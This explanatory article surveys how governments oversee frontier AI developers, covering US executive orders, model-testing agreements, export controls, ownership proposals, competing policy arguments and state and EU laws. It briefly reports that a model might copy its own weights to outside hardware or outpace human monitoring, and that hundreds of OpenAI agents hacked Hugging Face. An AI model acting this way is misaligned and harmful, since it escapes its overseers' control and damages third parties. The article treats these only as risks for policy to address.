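# State involvement in the governance of frontier AI research

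## Who governs frontier AI research, and what state involvement means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them, and a company that trains such systems is called a developer. State involvement means any part a government plays in this work, from seeing safety test results to owning a developer outright. So far, that part has been small by historical standards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how the US government might run AI development itself, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where states took a much larger role. Researchers disagree about whether states will take a similarly large role in AI, and whether they should.

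Frontier AI developers mostly govern their own research. Their executives and researchers decide what to work on and how much computing power to use for a training run. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers also decide how to guard them and which staff may access them. They then deploy the model internally, often using it for more AI research, before offering it to anyone else. Finally, someone senior decides that the model is ready for customers.

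The gap between what developers are responsible for and what they can do alone is widest in security. A developer can choose its research agenda without government help, but it may not be able to protect the results. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights without such help.

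### The light-touch starting point

Under light-touch oversight, developers set their own rules and check their own compliance, and the government makes only non-binding requests. The United States has mostly worked this way, with one exception that lasted less than fifteen months.

Each developer sets its own rules in a safety framework, a document in which it names the capabilities it would treat as warning signs, explains how it will test for them and commits to a response. The response might be telling an internal body or the government, adding safeguards or, in the extreme case, halting development. In September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI had promised to run tests at every doubling of effective compute (a measure that combines raw computing power with gains from better algorithms), Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. The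 capability thresholds were vaguer than the testing intervals. Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model at its AI Safety Level 4, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI named the benchmarks it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response. Because each company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results itself, it has a lot of discretion over how to handle an unwelcome result.

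The exception was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a large enough model or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover:

- training under way or planned, and the protection of that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
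- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a model was large enough to report if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, so the cluster rule covered roughly anyone equipped to finish a training run of that size within two weeks.

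The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, but companies were only required to report. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, they never had to run any particular test or report any particular capability. A developer could have found something alarming, reported it and carried on without breaking the reporting rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the revoked order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, so its revocation left none in force.

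On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI on voluntary testing. The new institute was housed in NIST, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The memorandums provided for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted at the time that the memorandums were not legally binding.

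In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary presented the change as a move away from regulation. But the center continued to evaluate models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. As of May 2026 it still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have granted it.

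### A scale of state involvement

Greater state involvement can mean very different things for AI engineers and executives. This section separates it into six steps, from the least intrusive to the most.

1. Seeing information. Developers tell the government what they are doing, as Executive Order 14110 made them do for large training runs.
2. Testing models. Government staff examine the model themselves. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals of this sort with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers also hand over versions with reduced safeguards for testing, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.
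3. Setting conditions. The developer has to change something or pay a price. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and when the company refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026, as Tom's Hardware recounts. The condition in this case was for fewer safeguards.
4. Deciding who gets access. On June 12, 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used an export control, a legal requirement to get permission before foreign persons or countries receive a technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.
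5. Directing research. Here the state chooses the goals and the pace. The nearest thing to an American example is still a proposal: in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to acquire AI that matches humans across the board. A government-led project of this kind could run in public bodies or through contracted companies.
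6. Owning the developer. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the government take 50% of the big AI companies.

A government need not take these steps in order. The US government decided who could use Fable 5 without ever having made testing compulsory. How strongly a government compels companies also varies separately from how far its involvement reaches. Executive Order 14110 compelled companies to do something quite mild, while the testing agreements let officials probe unreleased models but rely entirely on the companies' consent.

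### Ownership and control

Government shareholding is a poor guide to government control. In 2025 the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel by converting $11.1 billion of subsidy into equity. The holding is passive and came without board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*), so it gives the government no boardroom vote on what Intel makes. The Commerce Department, by contrast, needed no shares to take two of the world's most advanced AI models offline. It did so with the Fable 5 directive, a letter that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

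Nationalization in the strict sense means that the government takes both ownership and control of a company or industry. The ideas circulating in 2026 differ mainly in how much control comes with the stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The Sanders plan, by contrast, would combine a 50% share with board positions (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). A 5% holder without a board seat collects returns, while a 50% holder with directors on the board could also influence which research the company funds and when it releases a model.

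Many arrangements are possible between private control and full state ownership, and their terms could change. Dolan notes in a Reuters column, *Automatic for the people?*, that it is unclear how a government shareholder would use its influence, and that a minority stake could grow. Critics cited by Thubron worry about a government that is both shareholder and regulator, since it would profit from products it might need to stop. Kalash (2026) goes further in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, arguing that nationalization has already begun through subsidies, procurement, export controls and small stakes such as the one the Indian government may take in Sarvam AI. That is a very broad use of the word, and "soft nationalization" is a better label for a government gaining control through contracts, rules and pressure without full ownership.

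The US government could in principle shut private companies out of frontier AI without taking ownership of them. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of the supplies and services those contracts need. If the government started its own AI project and reserved the necessary computing power for it, nobody else could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the act appears to allow this, though Hastings-Woodhouse adds that its feasibility is open to dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

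### Rules on research and rules on release

In pre-release testing, the government examines a model before the developer offers it to others. The 2024 memorandums provide for it, as does the executive order of June 2, 2026. That order asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Executive Order 14110 applied earlier in development, requiring companies to report training runs while still planning them.

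The difference matters because some of the feared harms could happen without any customers using the model. A thief could steal the weights of a model that only the developer's staff use, or the staff could misuse it themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse also describes more speculative dangers, such as a powerful enough model copying its own weights to outside hardware before training had finished, or speeding up AI research beyond what humans can monitor. If these risks are serious, a test 30 days before release comes late, and a model that the company never releases may not be tested at all. If the main danger is that customers will use a model for cyberattacks, release is a sensible checkpoint.

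Rules on research are harder to write because nobody knows in advance exactly what a training run will produce, and new capabilities sometimes surprise even the developers. A regulator who wants to act before training has to rely on something measurable at that stage, which is presumably why the 2023 order counted computing operations, a rough proxy for danger.

Some measures can affect both customers and research. The Fable 5 directive appears to be a rule about customers, but it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who might have been using the models for research.

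### Four scenarios for where this could lead

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) group the possible outcomes into four scenarios. Both work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They think the present course of AI development is highly likely to end in human extinction, and their preferences among the scenarios follow from that belief.

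The light-touch scenario resembles the world of 2025. Private companies race each other with little government intervention. The government might require better security and help provide it, but chief executives or boards stay in control. In the US national project scenario, the government first helps secure domestic companies and puts export controls on AI, then becomes heavily involved in developing it. The government tries to keep powerful AI from China, hostile states and terrorists while advancing its own, probably by using AI to automate AI research. If the resulting system does what its makers intend, the United States gains a decisive advantage over every other country.

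Barnett and Scher favor an "off switch" followed by a halt. Countries would build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and would later use them to suspend frontier development, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, so for now they ask only for the switch. In the remaining scenario, threat of sabotage, the great powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing and strike in time. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but still weak enough for rival states to get in.

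Barnett and Scher rate the scenarios on four risks, including "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
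| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings cover only risks and reflect the judgment of Barnett and Scher, who openly favor one of the options. They list the drawbacks of a halt separately, including slower benefits from AI and great difficulty in carrying it out. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control, and who expects a lot from it in medicine or economic growth, could accept most of the ratings and still reject the ranking.

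Their prediction that the light-touch scenario will not last is easier to test. They expect private companies to build systems with too much military and economic importance for any government to leave alone, and they have seen no credible account of how the arrangement could stay stable. The Fable 5 directive came thirteen months later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known US use of export control authority of this kind. The directive fits the prediction, but a single intervention over a security scare does not amount to government control over the direction of research.

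A halt would also depend on verification, which means methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. If two countries agree that nobody will train a model above a certain size, each will want more than a signed assurance that the other has no undeclared data center. The same problem arises within one country. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report, but the value of a report depends on how well someone can check it, whether through inspections, access to records or, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, controls in the chips themselves. The checker also has to know what the rules are. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but the following month CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had still not released the text, so outsiders could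 not tell whether any developer was complying. Governments can do the checking, lend their legal powers to someone else who does it, or be the party being checked.

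## The case for leaving developers in the lead

Defenders of light-touch oversight want developers to keep deciding what to build and when to release it. Government staff would test models by invitation, and courts would deal with harm afterwards. They argue that competition finds better methods than central direction, that officials know too little to judge models, that the power to approve models invites favoritism and political punishment, and that delay helps foreign rivals. Someone can hold the position without accepting all four arguments. For example, a person who fears political abuse might oppose licensing even if there were no foreign rivals.

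The best-known defenders of leaving developers in the lead oppose different kinds of state involvement. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues mainly against government ownership. He rejects both full nationalization and equity stakes, but would accept broad-based taxes and generally applicable rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has concentrated on stopping mandatory review of models before release. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that Sacks also dislikes government stakes, although Trump had hinted at favoring them.

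### Competition as a search for better methods

Thierer treats a market as a way of discovering which technical approaches and business models work. Nobody knows this beforehand, so a country does better when many firms try different ones and the bad ideas fail. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. An official picking a national champion back then could easily have missed them.

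His historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices in the United States. The economist Alfred Kahn argued in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates. President Carter later put Kahn to work on the board's problems. Kahn concluded that the airlines' hold on the board was too strong for it to be reformed, and he helped abolish it.

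The airline case is stronger evidence against controls on prices and entry than against safety review. The Federal Aviation Administration still examines new aircraft, which takes five to nine years according to Daniel Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). That is slow, but it is separate from deciding where airlines may fly. Testing AI models for hacking ability likewise doesn't require setting their prices or limiting the number of developers, though expensive tests could still keep small firms out.

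The discovery argument also depends on what customers pay for. A developer profits directly from finding a cheaper way to train a model, but profits from finding a better way to keep a model from helping attackers only if customers notice or an attack would cost the developer money. Competition may therefore be a very good way to find capable products but only a moderately good way to find safe ones.

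### What officials can know

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gives the most careful version of the argument that too little is known about AI models for government to vet them. He explains that a drug has fixed chemical properties, so its risks can be measured even when they are complicated, while a language model's behavior comes from billions of parameters interacting with a nearly endless variety of inputs. Developers with full access to their own models still can't eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons doubts that a government office could do better, and he thinks a certificate of safety would give people false confidence.

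His example of a better way is Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic discovered the danger in its own tests and, without an order from any official, kept the model from the public and gave a small group of companies access so that they could improve their defenses.

The next few months reflected less well on both officials and developers. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, and Amazon researchers then found a possible way around them, according to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño 2026), a June commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The commentary recounts Anthropic's statement that it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured it the model was safe. The Commerce Department then restricted the model anyway. Officials had either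 missed something in testing or overreacted later, and the developer's superior knowledge had not settled the matter. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, which frightened White House officials, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

Lyons's argument also applies to developers. If a model's behavior is too uncertain for anyone to certify, the developer can't certify it either, so the uncertainty is as much a reason for caution as for release. A narrower argument, that officials can measure particular abilities but can't declare a model safe in general, holds up better. Contributors to Just Security, a law and policy journal, consider hacking skill the kind of testable criterion a regulator could base a threshold on. Castro opposes mandatory approval but still wants Congress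 to give CAISI more money to evaluate models, which would make little sense if government testers had nothing to contribute.

### The power to approve and the power to punish

Castro worries that technical decisions become political once a release needs permission. He asks readers to imagine how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have gone if the government could have held up every new Anthropic model until the company gave in. The Cato Institute had warned in May that an approval system would give the executive branch a weapon against companies and speech it disliked, according to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch Over Speech* (2026).

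Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute gives examples of officials pressuring companies in other industries. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened to revoke broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer thinks the temptation to pressure an AI developer would be even greater, because its model produces text on every political subject.

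Of the four premises, this one has the best evidence from 2026. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and according to a later R Street Institute commentary, no American company had received that label before. The civil liberties group EFF considers the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation, and a court issued a preliminary injunction against them. The policy institute CEPA sees a pattern in which the administration increased the pressure each time Anthropic refused a request. Londoño adds that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model after a reported White House request, and that nobody outside knows what made any of these models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. He calls the result a licensing system in disguise and considers it worse than drug regulation, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least has to decide on technical grounds and follow due process.

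But the government did all of this without an approval regime. It already had export controls and the supply chain designation, and refusing to create a licensing agency would take neither away. That is why Londoño, who opposes licensing, asks Congress for a statute with clear limits on what the executive may do. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, does want the government to be able to block a dangerous model in extraordinary situations, but under a rules-based process that insulates the decision from favoritism. The fear of abuse is therefore a better argument for passing a law with clear rules than for leaving things as they are.

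Informal government can also favor people with access to the president. On the morning Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order, Sacks called him and "derailed it," one official told Lawfare. Sacks's venture firm has stakes in many AI startups, and the Hindustan Times story describes administration officials privately researching whether he could profit by blocking regulation, though it reports no finding that he did. Sacks has also been inconsistent about government power. The day after Commerce cut off access to Fable 5, he defended the administration and said the next move was up to Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

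### What delay costs

Sacks opposes pre-release review mostly because of the delay it would cause. In June he estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it under an "FDA for AI" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In August he attacked a plan for a body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms. He called it a "DMV for AI" because he expected models to queue for tests like drivers at a licensing office. That quotation appears in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring piece about him.

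Sacks also cares about how long a review takes. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits him with getting a 30-day window and keeping the scheme voluntary. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Sacks called the change a "game changer" that would let developers comply without delaying releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. By his own estimate of the lead, a 90-day wait would use up a third to a half of it, and a 30-day wait would use up a ninth to a sixth.

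Even those fractions overstate the loss to research, because a developer waiting for permission to sell a model can still use it internally and train the next one. The wait delays revenue and customers' use of the model, which matter, but it needn't delay the work that produces the lead. Continued internal use does raise a different objection. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who worries about the risks of such use, warns in remarks reproduced by Encode that obstacles to release would lengthen the time in which outsiders can't examine a model.

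Delay harms people even when there is no foreign rival, because they go without a useful product. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* illustrates this with the heart drug propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure. Experts estimate that delays to drugs of this type cause thousands of deaths a year. The comparison is fair but incomplete without an estimate of the harm that drug review prevents.

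### Bostrom's open global investment model

Thierer and Sacks mostly explain what governments shouldn't do. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes an alternative. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Bostrom wants it to be developed by one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government would regulate these companies and promise not to seize them. He thinks the situation in 2025 was already fairly close to this model, so he aims partly to discourage moves away from it, such as nationalization.

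In his fullest example, an American company called AGI Corp sells shares to individuals, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Rival powers could also buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. Every share would earn profits, but a class A share would carry one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. The company might reserve the other classes for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares going to founders. Bostrom means the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be spread widely. Still, if founders held 1% of the shares, all in class C, and everyone else held class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

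The host government would keep a great deal of power. It could block a product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. It would give up the option to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom expects AI to move faster than regulators can write rules, so effective oversight might also require government representatives inside the company. That would go well beyond the light-touch oversight the United States has practiced.

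Investors would need reasons to believe the government's promise. Bostrom suggests writing it into laws and treaties, placing some data centers and model weights abroad, and letting politically powerful people own shares, so that a seizure would cost them money. He also floats a stronger guarantee, in which foreign countries would hold cryptographic keys and American data centers would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval.

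He compares the model with three others on how widely each spreads profits and influence, whether people who now hold power would accept it, and how practical it is. Practicality includes funding, speed and protection against spies. He also considers the risk of extreme concentrations of power and the effect on rivalry between states.

| Model | Who owns the project | Who pays | Main weakness, according to Bostrom |
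|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide, private and public | Mostly investors | Poorer populations have little influence |
| US Manhattan Project | US government | US government | Excludes the rest of the world and may concentrate power |
| International laboratory, like CERN | Member states | Member states | Hard to protect from espionage and slow to set up |
| Treaty consortium, like the satellite body Intelsat | Member states, with votes tied mostly to investment and use | Member states | Slow to negotiate, without private owners to resist seizure |

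Bostrom prefers his model to nationalization partly because he considers it fairer. A project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He calculates that ownership of such a project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. The gap is modest and depends on AGI shares being owned about as widely as other shares. The comparison also combines money with influence, although citizens have equal votes and shareholders don't.

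His institutional reasons are stronger. Company law and property rights already exist, while a new project would need new rules and a lot of public money. If a company and a government both hold power, they can check each other, whereas a secret project under the security services might answer to almost nobody. Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died.

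Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several should do the work. In the single-company version, the government could waive antitrust law, obstruct competitors and license only that company. Thierer would presumably call that a state-sponsored monopoly.

The arrangement depends on a working state. Courts have to enforce shareholders' rights even against the government, regulators have to be able to stop an unsafe product, and a new president has to honor a predecessor's promise. Bostrom's model would permit a measure like the Fable 5 directive, since he expects a host government to restrict foreign sales on security grounds, but foreign shareholders' votes would count for little when that happened. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models at the end of June 2026, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed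 signals* (2026) described the American approach as volatile. Thierer also relies on the state. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he asked Congress for a national policy framework for AI.

### Harm to outsiders, racing and legitimacy

An AI-assisted cyberattack can harm a hospital that never bought anything from the model's developer, and the model's price won't reflect the hospital's losses. The usual reply is that the hospital can sue. Sacks considers existing product liability and fraud law largely sufficient for now, and Lyons expects lawsuits to reveal, case by case, which design choices cause injury. Contributors to Just Security object that the industry opposes new AI laws on the ground that general law is adequate, then argues in court that general law was never meant for AI. Even if the hospital won, it couldn't collect more than the developer owned, which matters most for the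 largest disasters.

Some developers have raised the objection about racing themselves. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) observes that chief executives and whistleblowers concede that their uncontrolled race needs guardrails. Bostrom describes how a developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability may want to pause and add safeguards, but could lose the race by pausing if less careful competitors are close behind. In September, Sacks replied to Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so they can simply agree not to build superintelligence. He told them to stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended "so you can form a cartel," according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). His advice would work if the two companies were far ahead of everyone else and trusted each other.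 It is also hard to reconcile with his warning in June that every month counts in the competition with China.

The complaint about legitimacy is that a few unelected executives make decisions affecting everyone, and it applies even if those decisions are good. Even the Cato Institute commentary that condemned the Fable 5 directive acknowledges that exclusively private governance raises concerns about the rule of law. Thierer replies that many competing models give people a choice of perspectives and keep any one group from controlling information. Bostrom replies that a foreigner could at least buy shares in AGI Corp, but would have no say in the alternative, an American national project. He concedes that the public might see governments acting together as more legitimate than a company based in one country. Neither reply helps people who own no shares and can't escape the effects of AI by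 choosing a different chatbot. An American in that position can vote against the government but has no vote on a developer's board.

### Evidence that would count against the position

Sacks said in June that he was open to evidence: "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it." He didn't say in that interview how serious a problem would have to be. By September, after the Hugging Face attack, he was calling fears about AI a panic (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Defenders of light-touch oversight would be more persuasive if they said in advance what kind of incident would change their minds.

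Some findings would weaken parts of this case. If government testers regularly caught dangerous abilities that developers had missed, that would weaken Lyons's claim that private developers know more. If 30-day reviews ran for a couple of years while foreign developers got no closer, Sacks's argument about delay would lose most of its force. If a developer released a model despite a halt required by its own safety framework, because a rival was about to release one, that would be strong evidence that reputation and competition don't discipline companies enough. So would a serious injury caused by AI if courts found that no existing law applied.

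The fear of political punishment is harder to test, since the United States has never had a statutory approval system for AI models. A fair test would need a system with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. If that system treated a company the president disliked the same way as one whose executives gave to his campaigns, Castro and the Cato Institute would have to reconsider their concern.

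## The case for binding public oversight of private developers

Supporters of binding public oversight want private companies to keep developing frontier AI, but under rules that a public authority enforces. The companies would still raise the money, choose the research and own the models, but they would no longer decide alone what to disclose or who checks their safety claims. Under the strictest proposals, an official could keep a dangerous model off the market. Written rules would also bind the officials, the protection Londoño asked for after the Fable 5 directive.

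A developer that writes its own safety framework can rewrite it when a competitor starts to catch up. A legal duty is harder to drop, and it applies to the competitor too. Voluntary disclosure can also be uneven. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* finds that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers provide information that is consistent and sufficient to protect the public.

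Binding rules would also address the complaint that unelected executives choose the level of risk for everyone. Sam Altman said in an interview that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology." In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that most people would not accept that trade, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation. In the same poll, 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction, so many respondents want more than binding oversight of companies that continue building.

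### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed binding rules that it would itself have to obey. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the premise that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the safeguards. Under the proposal, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states develop common rules first and Congress then adopts them for the whole country.

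Under the testing scheme, Congress would first make CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, permanent and fund it. CAISI would also get classified computing facilities and the freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. Once it had enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. Its staff would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product as customers would use it. They could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

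OpenAI proposes two further kinds of checking. An independent auditor would examine each year whether a large developer had complied with the law and followed its own framework. Assessors certified by CAISI would also conduct periodic technical assessments of the most capable developers, whether or not a release was coming. Their first priorities would include models used inside the company and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

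The law would protect employees from retaliation if they reported credible concerns about severe risks, whether to company leaders or to regulators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that firings at OpenAI have exposed the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral, but the argument for legal protection doesn't depend on who was right about those firings. Outsiders will learn of some problems only if an employee tells them, and an employer's promise not to retaliate gives employees little protection if the employer also judges whether it has kept the promise.

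The weak point of OpenAI's blueprint is that it doesn't say what test result would make a release unlawful. If CAISI found that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, a developer that disagreed could publish the finding, explain its disagreement and release the model. OpenAI does call for "enforceable consequences" when companies fail to meet safety obligations, so a penalty might follow later. A commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* noticed the same gap. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser also quoted there, thought the arrangement reasonable because testing by a civilian agency, mostly outside classified settings, would keep it from becoming a licensing regime.

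Congress would also override state laws covering the same risks. OpenAI describes the state requirements as a foundation to build on, so the override need not weaken them. But Congress could end the states' powers on the day it passed the law, while mandatory testing would wait until CAISI was ready. If CAISI never became ready, companies would have a single national rulebook without mandatory testing, and states could no longer set stricter rules to protect the public.

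### What existing laws can demand

California, New York and Illinois have already passed the laws that OpenAI wants Congress to build on. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). The three states' laws use nearly the same definitions. They keep the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations from Executive Order 14110 and place the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard because developers operate their models nationwide.

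The European Union's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. It imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and extra duties on those with the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

| Law | Start | What it demands | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2, 2026 | Documents, risk reduction and incident reports; the Commission can also test a model or order its withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
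| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Similar documents, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
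| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | SB 813 on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary assessments of AI systems; registration and standards for auditors | None for a developer that declines an assessment |

Under the three state transparency laws, officials mostly receive documents. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for missing or false documents, for unreported incidents and for breaking its own safety framework. Fines for breaking the framework make voluntary commitments enforceable, but the developer still decides what to commit to. A company that commits to halt at a precise test score takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "consider appropriate measures," so the fines may encourage developers to write vague commitments. New York's new office for AI, inside the Department of Financial Services, can at least write implementing rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

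Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials, although the developer may insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that faithfully followed a poor framework.

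California's two newer laws address the supply of people who can do such work. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations to assess AI systems under a voluntary scheme, according to a California State Senate press release. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Neither law, as reported, requires developers to submit models, but the registry could help Illinois companies find an auditor by 2028.

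Maximum penalties are far higher in Europe than in New York or Illinois. Under the European rules, a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million. (The €15 million figure only matters for companies with turnover below €500 million.) In New York or Illinois, the same developer would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, or about 26 minutes of turnover, and at most $3 million for each later one. It would need 201 violations in one state before its fines passed the European maximum.

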